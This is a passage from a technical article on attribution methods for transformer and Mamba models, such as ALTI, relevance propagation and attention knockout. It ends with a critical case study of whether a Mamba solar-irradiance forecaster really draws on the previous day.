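Here $f$ applies the value matrix and then the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. For a layer with several heads, one adds their vectors before measuring the length, so opposing vectors cancel as they do in the model.

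The correction is modest for a typical token, because the length of $f(x)$ is usually within about 22% of the average. But in one head of BERT's second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could differ 13-fold in their contributions. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its weight, so a plot of the weights would not show that the model discounts common words.

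Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths, compared with 21.0% for a program designed for the task. Vector lengths are therefore a better guide than weights to which words correspond, but the test doesn't measure how much each German word influenced the translation.

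A vector's length also says nothing about its direction. If one position adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, both get a large score although they cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each position's vector comes to the output of the whole attention block. Their method, ALTI, computes the share

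$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

where $y_i$ is the block's output, $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of it that comes from position $j$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. $T_i$ includes the residual path and the normalisation as well as the weights and values.

In the four-step example from the first section, the attention weights were 61%, 8%, 8% and 22%. The ALTI shares are 9%, 59%, 0% and 32%, which match what each step added to the output. But ALTI shares cannot be negative, so they don't show an engineer when a reading lowered the forecast. If one reading adds 1.5 to the output and another subtracts 0.5, the first gets a share of 100% and the second gets 0%.

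### Following information through the layers

Suppose that after layer 1, 70% of the vector at Monday 6 pm comes from the 5 pm reading and 30% from the 6 pm reading. If that vector then supplies 80% of the forecasting position's vector in layer 2, the 5 pm reading contributes 56% through it and the 6 pm reading 24%. ALTI makes this calculation along every route through the network by multiplying the layers' matrices of shares, as attention rollout does with matrices of weights.

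Ferrando and colleagues compared these methods on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest, from 5% to 50% of the text, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. On short reviews, the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.134 for multiplying vector lengths across layers, and 0.074 for rollout. It was 0.223 for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one.

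ALTI stops at the last layer's vector and excludes the classifier that turns it into a prediction, so it gives the same map for the "positive" score as for the "negative" one. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes the Value Zeroing score, which covers the whole block, on the grounds that components other than attention can considerably change how information mixes.

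### When an input changes the weights

Rollout, norm-based analysis and ALTI all take the computed weights as given. For one head with single numbers as values, the gradient also has a second part, which comes from the change in the weights:

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = \underbrace{a_{t,s}\,\frac{\partial v_s}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{through the value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{r \le t} v_r\,\frac{\partial a_{t,r}}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{through the weights}}$$

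If $s$ is an earlier step, its input affects only its own key and value within this layer. Writing $z_s$ for its score, the second part then simplifies to

$$a_{t,s}\,(v_s - o_t)\,\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_s}$$

Raising a step's score therefore raises the output only if that step's value is above the current output. The table applies this to the four-step example, treating all four as earlier steps and assuming that a small rise in an input raises its value and its score by the same amount. The figures are rounded.

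| Step | Through the value | Through the weights | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | −0.365 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.355 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.083 | −0.058 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.068 | 0.292 |

The first part alone ranks step 1 highest, while the full gradient ranks step 2 highest. Jain and Wallace measured only the first part because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. An ordinary gradient includes both parts, and so does occlusion if the model recomputes its weights after the input is changed.

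The second part can matter even more in Mamba. In the earlier example, raising the third input from 1 to 2 lowered the output, but the value part alone would have predicted a rise of 0.09.

The value part alone is enough to tell an engineer how much of today's forecast came from a reading, given the weights the model computed. The engineer needs both parts to find out what the forecast would have been with a different reading.

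### Subtracting position bias

An attention head may give the first hour of every window a weight of about 0.10, whatever happened in that hour. One can estimate this baseline by putting neutral content, such as an irrelevant passage in a text or a typical reading in a series, at each position and recording its weight. Suppose the baseline is 0.10 for the first hour and 0.004 for lag 60, and today's weights are 0.11 and 0.02. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.010 for the first hour and 0.016 for lag 60, so lag 60 now ranks higher.

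If position adds a fixed amount to the score, as in ALiBi, it multiplies the weight before the softmax normalises it. Dividing by the baseline therefore fits the mechanism better than subtracting it. In this example, the first hour's weight is 1.1 times its baseline and lag 60's is 5 times its baseline, so the order is the same as with subtraction but the gap is much wider.

Hidden attention weights can need the same correction. Ali and colleagues compared versions of a Mamba image classifier that put the classification token, which is used to predict the class, at different positions in the sequence. On average across the test images, the patches near that token had the most influence on it, so the location of peak influence depended on where the designers had placed the token.

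Removing position bias helps find content that attracted unusual attention, such as a relevant passage in the middle of a long text. But it makes the weight a worse measure of influence. The layer still multiplied the first hour's value by 0.11, so if that value is large, the forecast depends on it, even if the hour's content had little to do with its weight.

### Relevance propagation through attention

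Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network until every input has a share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives its guiding principle, conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output being explained. AttnLRP, a version for transformers from 2024, works roughly as follows:

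1. Assign the whole output, such as a forecast or the score of one class, to the last layer as its relevance.
2. At each linear layer, divide an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one added.
3. At activation functions and normalisation layers, pass the relevance through unchanged.
4. Where attention multiplies a weight by a value, give half of the product's relevance to each.
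5. Pass the weights' share back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

Splitting credit equally between the two factors of a product prevents double counting. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each one credit for the whole product, which doubles the total.

For the softmax, AttnLRP approximates the function by a straight line around the current scores. The relevance of score $z_s$ is

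$$R(z_s) = z_s\Big(R(a_s) - a_s \sum_r R(a_r)\Big)$$

In the four-step example, the output of 0.70 is split equally between the values and the weights, with 0.35 going to each. Of the weights' 0.35, step 1's weight receives 0.03. Step 1's score, however, receives −0.37, because the high score reduced step 2's weight and so lowered the output. ALTI and vector lengths cannot show this effect.

The rule can assign different relevance to sets of scores that produce the same output. Steps 2 and 3 have scores of zero, so those scores get no relevance. Adding 1 to all four scores would leave every weight and the output unchanged, but it would raise the relevance of step 2's score from 0 to 0.18. The straight-line approximation also leaves a constant term, so the scores' relevance doesn't add up to the relevance the weights received. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in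 Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which used an earlier version of this approach, divided the constant equally among the inputs.

Ali and colleagues describe a simpler variant that treats the softmax and the normalisation as constants and passes all the relevance through the values. In the example, each step's relevance is then its weight times its value, and the relevance adds up exactly. However, this variant again omits the second part of the gradient.

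All these rules take little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as each input multiplied by a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass, and applies it to trained forecasting transformers. It then averages each input's absolute relevance over the data. This ranks inputs by how much the forecaster relies on them in general, but no longer shows whether they raise or lower the forecast. Positional encodings also contribute to the scores, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier transformer versions of LRP failed to attribute relevance to positions.

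### Attribution maps for Mamba

Ali and colleagues adapted two transformer methods, rollout and attribution, to hidden attention. Their version of rollout first averages each layer's matrices over all channels. Their attribution method also accounts for the class being explained. In each layer, it multiplies the averaged matrix by the averaged gradient for the block's output and sets negative results to zero. The gradient lets the method reflect the gate, which the hidden attention matrix leaves out.

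They tested both on photographs, using small versions of a Mamba classifier and a vision transformer. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good method gives a low area when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and a high area when the least relevant are blacked out first.

| Method | Mamba, most relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
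|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, averaged over layers | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

Attribution was better than the other methods at finding the transformer's most and least relevant pixels. For Mamba, it was best at finding the most relevant pixels, but rollout was better at finding the least relevant ones. Ali and colleagues warn against using these numbers to call either architecture more explainable. Mamba's areas were lower in five of the six comparisons, which may only mean that black patches disturb it more than they disturb the transformer.

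They also checked whether the maps outlined the main object in each photograph. Attribution classified 74.7% of pixels correctly for Mamba and 79.3% for the transformer. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model can recognise an object by something outside it, and a faithful map of such a model would score badly.

### Relevance propagation through Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found an example of this, a photograph in which a Chinese watermark influenced the classification. To develop their method, they multiplied each input by its gradient and looked for the places in a Mamba block where the total relevance changed on the way back. They changed the calculation in three places:

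- **Activation function.** Mamba's activation multiplies a number $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method treats that factor as a constant.
- **Recurrence.** The fade, write and read coefficients all depend on the input. The method treats them as constants too, as if the layer were an ordinary state-space layer with those coefficients.
- **Gate.** The gate multiplies two quantities that both come from the input, so the relevance doubles. The method treats half of the product as a constant.

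Multiplying each input by its gradient in this modified network then measures that input's influence on the output. Small discrepancies remain because the network's bias terms also contribute to the output but don't come from any input.

Within one channel, the second change makes an input's contribution equal to its hidden attention weight times its value. In the example with inputs of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the contributions are 7.41, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, which add up exactly to the output of 7.68. However, they do not show that raising the third input would lower the output.

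Rezaei Jafari and colleagues thus deliberately drop the path through the weights, and their experiments support the choice. They tested explanations by removing words or image patches, first from least to most relevant and then from most to least relevant. The score was the difference between the areas under the two curves of the model's output. Restoring the path through the recurrence's coefficients cut the score from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on photographs.

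The full gradient describes the model's response more completely than the value part does, but only for tiny changes, and the test removes whole words. Multiplying the gradient by the entire input extends a linear estimate well beyond the range where it is accurate, because the step size sits inside an exponential and makes the response strongly curved. The result therefore favours the value part for predicting the effect of deletions. For a small change, such as a slight correction to a meter reading, the full gradient could be the better predictor.

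The same team used relevance to check why a model answered correctly. They hid a passkey at eleven depths among repeated noise sentences and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba for it. The most relevant tokens were those of the passkey, so in this test the model used the right part of the text. Accuracy alone could not have shown this, because a model can produce the right token from irrelevant material.

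### Faithfulness and cost

The table combines two comparisons on the same collection of short film reviews. The BERT column gives the fall in probability that Ferrando and colleagues measured. The Mamba column gives the difference between areas that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A random ranking scored −0.11 on that model. Higher is better in both columns, but the scales differ, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

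| Method | BERT | Mamba | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.11 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 | Many passes (100 steps for BERT) |
| Rollout | 0.07 | 0.43 | One forward pass and matrix products |
| Vector lengths, multiplied across layers | 0.13 | | One forward pass and matrix products |
| ALTI | 0.32 | | One forward pass and matrix products |
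| Mamba attribution | | 0.63 | One forward and one backward pass, and matrix products |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | | 0.96 | One forward and one backward pass |
| MambaLRP | | 1.25 | One forward and one backward pass |

Rollout did worst on BERT but beat both gradient methods on Mamba, so a method's ranking on one architecture is a poor guide to its ranking on another. Each team also found that its own method performed best. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, especially on forecasting models, which neither team tested.

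Matrix products take little compute for a 168-hour window but a lot for long texts. For Mamba, rollout has to construct a hidden attention matrix for every channel. Each matrix has 67 million entries for a text of 8,192 tokens, and about half of them are zero. MambaLRP avoids constructing these matrices, but it has to store the network's activations for the backward pass.

Deleting words also produces text unlike the training data, so part of the measured effect may be the model's reaction to damaged input. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests favour methods that work by changing the input.

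### Cutting links between positions

Setting the weight between two tokens to zero inside the network shows whether the model relies on that link. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this with hidden attention weights in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They used 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. They cut the links from chosen tokens to the last token in nine neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed.

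Cutting the links from the subject ("Beats Music") lowered that probability in Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2. The drop was largest in layers somewhat past the middle. The relation words ("is owned by") mattered in GPT-2's earliest layers but only in the later layers of the state-space models.

GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first token, while the state-space models did not. Nguyen and colleagues had found that the hidden attention weight on the first token dominates in the later layers of Falcon-Mamba. Together, these results suggest that this weight has little influence on factual recall. However, the two teams used different inputs, and Endy and colleagues cut only the links to the last token.

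Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's features into thirds by their learned fade rates, though how quickly a feature actually fades also depends on the step sizes. Cutting the subject's links in the slowest third had much the same effect as cutting them in all features, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. This fits Airlangga and colleagues' finding that slow channels carry the first item of a list.

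Cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This result remains unexplained. An intervention can evidently put a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, so even a large change in the output doesn't always show what the cut link normally does.

Cutting a link also changes less than removing a token. The subject's step size still weakens whatever came before it, the short convolution still carries the subject's content to the next few positions, and information can still reach the last token through the words in between. Nine layers also make up more than a third of the smallest models, where the drops were much larger than in the bigger ones.

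### Models whose weights are exact contributions

Designers can avoid most of these corrections by building a model that adds up separate contributions. An early example is RETAIN, a 2016 model that predicts illness from hospital records. Two recurrent networks compute the weights, but each visit's vector in the weighted sum is a linear function of that visit's data alone, so it contains no information from other visits.

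Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, give a more recent design, GATSM. A small network transforms each reading without seeing any other variable or time step, and attention then combines the results. With a single head, the prediction at step $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{u \le t} \sum_{m} a_{t,u}\; w_m\, f_m(x_{u,m})$$

where $x_{u,m}$ is variable $m$ at step $u$, $f_m$ is its learned transformation and $w_m$ is a fixed output weight. Each term is one reading's exact contribution. No earlier layer has mixed the time steps, and no later layer changes the result except, in classification, a final conversion to probabilities.

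A plot of GATSM's attention weights alone would not show the size or sign of the transformed readings. The weights also depend on the whole history, so the gradient still has a second part, which comes from how the weights change when an input changes.

On air-quality data, the average weights were higher at the start and end of the window than in the middle. Kim and colleagues infer that the current concentration of fine particles depends on the initial and recent states. The model has only one attention layer, so this U-shaped pattern cannot come from influence building up over many layers, but the positional encoding could still favour the ends. Lengthening the window would test that possibility, and averaging the contributions instead of the weights would show whether the first hours affected the predictions.

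Exact contributions can also be wrong about the world. The model learned a relationship in which particle pollution starts to fall once sulphur dioxide gets very high, which contradicts what is known about air quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such cases. Transparency helped here because the error was visible in the plot of a single learned function.

They compared GATSM with a transformer on eight data sets, averaging the results of five runs. They scored the first three data sets by $R^2$ (the share of variance explained), the next three by the area under the ROC curve (where random guessing scores 0.5), and the last two by accuracy.

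| Data set | GATSM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Rainfall | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Air quality | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| Heartbeat | 0.843 | 0.690 |
| Mortality | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| Sepsis | 0.797 | 0.789 |
| LSST (astronomy) | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| NATOPS (hand signals) | 0.956 | 0.967 |

GATSM had the best average rank of all 16 models, but that partly reflects the choice of data sets. Energy and heartbeat are small data sets on which the transformer may have overfitted, and the energy scores varied widely between runs. On mortality and sepsis, models that saw only the latest time step did about as well as GATSM or the transformer. The transformer beat GATSM on all four data sets where Kim and colleagues found that history clearly mattered, especially on air quality and LSST. They attribute the gap to interactions between variables, which a sum of separate contributions cannot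 fully represent.

GATSM can also be slow when there are many variables, since each needs its own transformation. It processed about 4,900 mortality samples per second, while the transformer processed 161,900, although GATSM was slightly faster than the transformer on the air quality data.

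## Does a Mamba solar forecaster really look back a day?

Unlike GATSM, few forecasters are built from exact contributions. More often, engineers train several standard architectures, apply one attribution method to each and compare the profiles over time. *Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (Hoang, 2025) did this with SHAP. The Mamba model's profile peaked at both ends of a 24-hour window, while the transformer's peaked only at the latest step. Hoang concluded that Mamba draws on the previous day's cycle and that the transformer depends on current conditions, but the published results cannot rule out other explanations that fit the same profiles.

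### The models and their SHAP profiles

The models forecast global horizontal irradiance, the power of the sunlight reaching a square metre of level ground, one hour ahead in Ho Chi Minh City. The data are satellite estimates for 105 neighbouring grid cells. Hoang trained ten models on data from 2011 to 2018, used 2019 to decide when to stop training, and tested them on 2020. The inputs included past irradiance, cloud type, temperature, humidity, the sun's position, the time of day and year, and clear-sky irradiance, an estimate of the sunlight that would arrive without clouds.

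| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,817 | 24.26 |
| Informer | 2,847 | 24.90 |
| TSMixer | 2,849 | 25.66 |
| TCN | 2,856 | 25.32 |
| LSTM | 2,859 | 26.87 |
| iTransformer | 2,870 | 25.62 |
| Mamba | 3,006 | 25.84 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,166 | 27.84 |
| CNN-LSTM | 3,274 | 29.81 |
| 1D-CNN | 3,549 | 32.44 |

Mamba ranked seventh by mean squared error, with an error 6.7% higher than the transformer's. Hoang mentions no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the architecture. In the same study, changing how a smaller transformer was trained made a difference as large as the gap between Mamba and the full transformer. The smaller model's mean absolute error was 25.35 when trained from scratch and 23.78 when trained to imitate the larger one.

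For the SHAP analysis, Hoang used an approximation based on gradients. It compares the actual window $x$ with a background window $x'$ from the training data. It then picks a point part of the way from one to the other and takes the gradient of the forecast $f$ there. The credit of input $j$ is roughly the average, over many such points, of

$$(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Hoang explained 400 daytime forecasts from the test year, using 20 windows as the background. In the profiles, t-0 is the latest step in the window and t-23 is the oldest.

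For Mamba, clear-sky irradiance at t-23 received the most credit. The cosine of the hour at t-23 also ranked high, as did cloud type, the sine of the hour and the ground's reflectivity at t-0. Almost all of the transformer's credit went to inputs at t-0, mainly the sine and cosine of the hour and cloud type.

Hoang also breaks down individual Mamba forecasts. In one high forecast, the output rose from an average of 0.202 to 1.047 on the model's internal scale. Cloud type at t-0 added 0.09 and clear-sky irradiance at t-23 added 0.08, together a fifth of the rise. In a forecast of 0.034, clear-sky irradiance at t-23 subtracted 0.05.

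According to Hoang, Mamba uses its state to combine current conditions with information from the previous day, while the transformer largely ignores the past. This interpretation holds only if t-23 is a day before the forecast hour and the attribution to t-23 comes from what happened that day.

### How long is a step?

Hoang describes the look-back window both as 24 steps and as 48 half-hour steps. Because the forecast is for t+1, t-23 is 24 hours before the forecast hour if the steps are hourly. If they last half an hour, it is only about 12 hours before, and a peak there would not correspond to the same hour the day before.

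The time steps are more likely hourly than half-hourly. *Forecasting Global Horizontal Irradiance Using Deep Learning*, the project's web page, describes ten years of hourly measurements with 87,600 time steps, which is the number of hours in ten 365-day years. Half-hourly steps would give 175,200.

The SHAP values also fit hourly steps better than half-hour steps. In Ho Chi Minh City the sun is nearly always down 12 hours before a daytime hour, so with half-hour steps, clear-sky irradiance at t-23 would be zero for almost every forecast in the analysis. It would be odd for an input that is almost always zero to get the most credit, or to raise one forecast and lower another. The code that builds the windows would show which step length was used.

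### A day ago is also the edge of the window

Hoang chose a 24-hour window to cover one full daily cycle. With hourly steps, the oldest step in the window, t-23, is also the only one at the same time of day as the forecast hour, so the profile cannot show whether t-23 gets credit because it is a day old or because it comes first.

An edge effect is plausible. Falcon Mamba, a language model, recalled facts best from the start and end of a list, which shows that a Mamba model can favour both ends of its input without a daily cycle. But that result measured recall accuracy, not SHAP credit, so it doesn't explain the solar profile.

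As with recall, fading alone cannot explain the peak, because it shrinks the input from t-23 more than the one from t-12. Something about the first step's position or content has to outweigh the fading.

Choosing daytime forecasts may also have deepened the middle of the U. Suppose the sun rises at 6 am and sets at 6 pm, and consider the eleven forecast hours from 7 am to 5 pm.

| Input step | Hours before the forecast hour | Forecast hours with the sun up at that step |
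|---|---|---|
| t-0 | 1 | 10 of 11 |
| t-5 | 6 | 5 of 11 |
| t-11 | 12 | 0 of 11 |
| t-17 | 18 | 5 of 11 |
| t-23 | 24 | 11 of 11 |

Irradiance and clear-sky irradiance are both zero at night. The SHAP approximation multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input's actual and background values. If the background windows also end in daytime, both values are often zero in the middle of the window, so these inputs get little attribution there, however strongly the model would respond to them. Hoang does not give the hours of the 20 background windows.

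This effect cannot account for the whole result. The cosine of the hour varies as much at t-11 as at t-23, but it ranked high at t-23. The same explanation method showed no peak at t-23 for the transformer. So Mamba probably does respond to something at that step.

### What the leading inputs contain

The two leading inputs at t-23 contain no weather. Hoang computed clear-sky irradiance from the solar zenith angle $z$, the angle between the sun and the vertical:

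$$\max(0,\ 0.7 \times 1366.1 \times \cos z)$$

Here 1,366.1 W/m² is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, and 0.7 is the share assumed to get through. At a given place, the calculated clear-sky irradiance depends only on the date and time, and at any given hour it changes by less than 5 W/m² from one day to the next. Its value at t-23 is therefore nearly equal to its value at the forecast hour.

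The cosine of the hour matches perfectly. If the hour at t-0 is $h$, then

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(h-23)}{24}\Big) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(h+1)}{24}\Big)$$

and the right-hand side is the cosine of the forecast hour.

The latest step is less convenient because the sun moves in the hour before the forecast. The table gives clear-sky irradiance in W/m², calculated from Hoang's formula for an equinox at latitude 10.5°. Hours are in solar time.

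| Forecast hour | Value at t-0 | Value at t-23 | Value at the forecast hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 243 | 470 | 470 |
| Noon | 908 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 pm | 665 | 470 | 470 |

For example, suppose that at 7 am the clouds let through half of the clear-sky irradiance, about 122 of 243 W/m². A simple forecaster keeps this fraction constant and multiplies it by the clear-sky value at t-23, which gives 235 W/m² for 8 am. A second forecaster keeps the same fraction but calculates the sun's height at 8 am from the hour and date at t-0, and it also gives 235 W/m².

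For the first forecaster, SHAP would assign credit to t-0 and t-23 but not to the steps in between, which the forecaster never uses. For the second, it would assign credit only to t-0. The first profile looks like Mamba's and the second like the transformer's. Yet the two forecasts agree almost exactly at every hour, and neither forecaster uses yesterday's weather.

The inputs Hoang names fit this account well. Current cloud type received a lot of credit in both models. Most of the remaining credit went to clock information, at t-23 in Mamba and at t-0 in the transformer. Hoang does not name yesterday's irradiance or cloud among Mamba's leading inputs. The transformer also forecast more accurately than Mamba with almost no credit on earlier steps, which suggests that yesterday's weather adds little to a forecast one hour ahead.

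Hoang writes that Mamba "explicitly leverages 24-hour periodic dependencies". This is probably right in the weak sense that the model seems to use clock values, which repeat every 24 hours. But a forecaster could get those values without a look-back window if its designer supplied them for the forecast hour. The stronger claim, that the model combines today's conditions with information about the previous day, has little support.

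### SHAP credit is not an internal weight

SHAP measures influence on the forecast, and Hoang does not report Mamba's hidden attention weights. The study is therefore no evidence that these weights are U-shaped, even though Hoang calls Mamba's profile an "attention pattern". The weights could be flat over time if the layer wrote the clear-sky value at t-23 into a channel that the forecast is very sensitive to.

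Redundant inputs make the credit harder to interpret. A model can get the height of the sun at the forecast hour from clear-sky irradiance at t-23, the zenith angle at t-23, or the hour and date at any step. It could rely on any of these and make nearly the same forecasts, so two training runs of the same architecture might have quite different profiles.

A small background adds noise, because the average of 20 randomly chosen values typically misses the true average by about 0.22 standard deviations. If the 20 windows happened to contain more mornings than afternoons, the credit assigned to every clock input would shift.

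In a second sensitivity test, Hoang changed each input variable by 10% and measured the average change in Mamba's output. The order was different, with cloud type first at about 0.008, the cosine of the hour second at 0.007 and clear-sky irradiance third at 0.0045. This test is also hard to interpret, because cloud type is a category code, so adding 10% to it has no physical meaning, and 10% of a cosine near zero is almost no change. The test also ranks whole variables, so it gives no information about t-23.

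### A transformer whose attention peaks at the latest step

A study of nuclear accidents has the opposite gap, because it reports internal weights but no attribution to compare them with. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to imitate a slow physical simulation of a reactor that loses the cooling water for its components. The model receives the last ten steps of temperatures, pressures, water levels and safety-system states, and predicts the next step, 15 minutes later. It covers a 72-hour accident by feeding its own predictions back in.

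Jeong and colleagues examined the attention from the latest position in the last layer, averaged over four heads. In one accident scenario, the largest weight fell on the latest step in 94.3% of predictions. Across 42 scenarios, the median share was 95.0%, and the share exceeded 90% in every scenario.

This is a clear recency pattern, but usually a mild one. In the single scenario, the latest step had a median weight of 0.29, compared with 0.1 if all ten steps were weighted equally, so most of the weight lay on earlier steps. The peak grew when conditions changed quickly, reaching 0.8 during a burst 20 hours into the accident, and fell to between 0.25 and 0.34 in the quiet period that followed.

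Jeong and colleagues also averaged the weight each moment received over all ten windows containing it, and this average stayed close to 0.1 throughout. That result is almost guaranteed, because each moment passes through all ten positions as the window slides forward, and the weights on those positions sum to 1. The average would therefore hide almost any preference for recent or early steps.

Despite the recency pattern, accurate forecasts also depend on earlier steps. After the attention layers, the model takes a second weighted average over all ten positions and predicts from that. When Jeong and colleagues replaced this average with the latest position alone, the median $R^2$ of the 72-hour forecasts fell from 0.919 to 0.461. A plot of only the self-attention weights would not show this second average, through which earlier positions enter the prediction directly.

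The weights in the second average tended to rise and fall with the speed of change in the reactor in 38 of the 42 scenarios, though the median rank correlation was only 0.27. Jeong and colleagues present all of these maps as descriptive evidence, not proof of a mechanism, and cite the dispute over whether attention explains predictions.

The ten steps span only 2.25 hours, so these weights could not show a daily rhythm even if the model had learned one. They also describe only one layer, so they don't confirm Hoang's finding that recent inputs received more SHAP credit in a transformer, even though the two plots look alike.

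### Attribution methods on data with known answers

Attribution methods for time series can be tested on data built so that the informative inputs are known. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made 70 such data sets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They started from random series, chose a block of variables and time steps, and added a constant to that block for one class and subtracted it for the other, so a model could tell the classes apart only by using that block.

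They then trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy. The attribution methods included gradients, occlusion and Gradient SHAP, which is closely related to the method Hoang used. For many combinations of model and method, the highlighted inputs were not the informative ones, and removing them often reduced accuracy little more than removing inputs ranked at random.

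The methods were better at identifying informative time steps than informative variables. When a step was informative, they tended to highlight nearly all of its variables. The choice of architecture affected the results more than the choice of attribution method, so a difference between two architectures' profiles may partly reflect how well the method works on each.

If this carries over to the solar models, the evidence that something at t-23 matters to Mamba is stronger than the evidence that clear-sky irradiance is what matters. That weakens the case for both Hoang's reading and the clock explanation, because the clock explanation depends on which inputs at t-23 were credited.

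The benchmark is a limited guide here because it contains only classification tasks and no Mamba models. Ismail and colleagues also point out that a model may not need every informative input, so a method that leaves out a redundant input may score lower even if it describes the model correctly.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-stage correction. The first stage masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. The second repeats this for single variables, but only at the steps that mattered in the first stage. An input's final importance is the product of the two scores. In their experiments, this improved the maps substantially. For a 24-step solar window, it would take little compute, since the first stage needs only 24 maskings per forecast.

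*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), a follow-up on the same benchmark, tested a training method meant to make models' attributions clearer. The method helped convolutional networks and a kind of LSTM on most of the data sets, but transformers still had the worst interpretability. This is a reason for caution about the transformer's profile in the solar study too, where 23 of 24 steps received near-zero credit.

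### Tests that would separate the explanations

Three explanations of the peak at t-23 remain. The step may matter because it comes first in the input, because it contains clock values for the forecast hour, or because yesterday's weather at that hour helps the forecast. The table gives the result each explanation predicts, assuming hourly steps.

| Test | The step comes first | Clock values | Yesterday's weather |
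|---|---|---|---|
| 36-hour window | Peak moves to t-35 | Peak stays at t-23 | Peak stays at t-23 |
| 48- or 72-hour window | Peak moves to t-47 or t-71 | Credit at t-23, t-47 or t-71, in any mixture | Peak stays at t-23, perhaps with smaller ones a day or two earlier |
| Clock values for the forecast hour added as inputs | Peak stays | Peak shrinks or disappears | Irradiance and cloud at t-23 keep their credit |
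| Weather at t-23 replaced with another day's | Forecast changes, as it does for any step placed first | Forecast hardly changes | Forecast changes |
| Model before training | Peak may already be there | No peak | No peak |
| Artificial series with the information at lag 12 | Peaks at t-11 and t-23 | Peak at t-11 only | Peak at t-11 only |

If the window is doubled to 48 hours, its oldest step is again at the same time of day as the forecast hour, so a peak at t-47 could come from the window's edge or from a clock value as useful as the one at t-23. A 36-hour window avoids this ambiguity because its oldest step is at the opposite time of day. Irradiance is zero at that step for daytime forecasts, so one should look for the peak in inputs that also vary at night, such as humidity or the cosine of the hour.

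Accuracy would be a poor way to judge the result. *Comparative analysis of deep learning techniques for global horizontal irradiance forecasting* (2025), a study of US cities, concluded that changing the window size does not necessarily improve performance. The nuclear model's one-step-ahead error was also almost the same with windows of 3, 10 and 30 steps. A model can therefore shift its reliance from one step to another without visibly changing its error.

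Removing the hour, the sun's position and clear-sky irradiance from the data could give a misleading result. Past irradiance still indicates the time of day, so a model without these inputs might use yesterday's irradiance to estimate how high the sun will be. The credit at t-23 would then move to a weather variable, and the model would appear to depend on yesterday's weather. Supplying all three values for the forecast hour avoids this, because the model no longer needs to infer them from past inputs.

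To test whether the model remembers yesterday's weather, one can replace the irradiance, cloud type and humidity at t-23 with values from the same hour on another day in the same month, leaving the clock inputs unchanged. Ismail and colleagues drew their replacements from the distribution that generated the data, so that unusual inputs could not explain a drop in accuracy. Values from other days are the nearest equivalent for real data. A single sunny hour in an overcast day would still be unusual, so replacing several neighbouring hours together would be safer.

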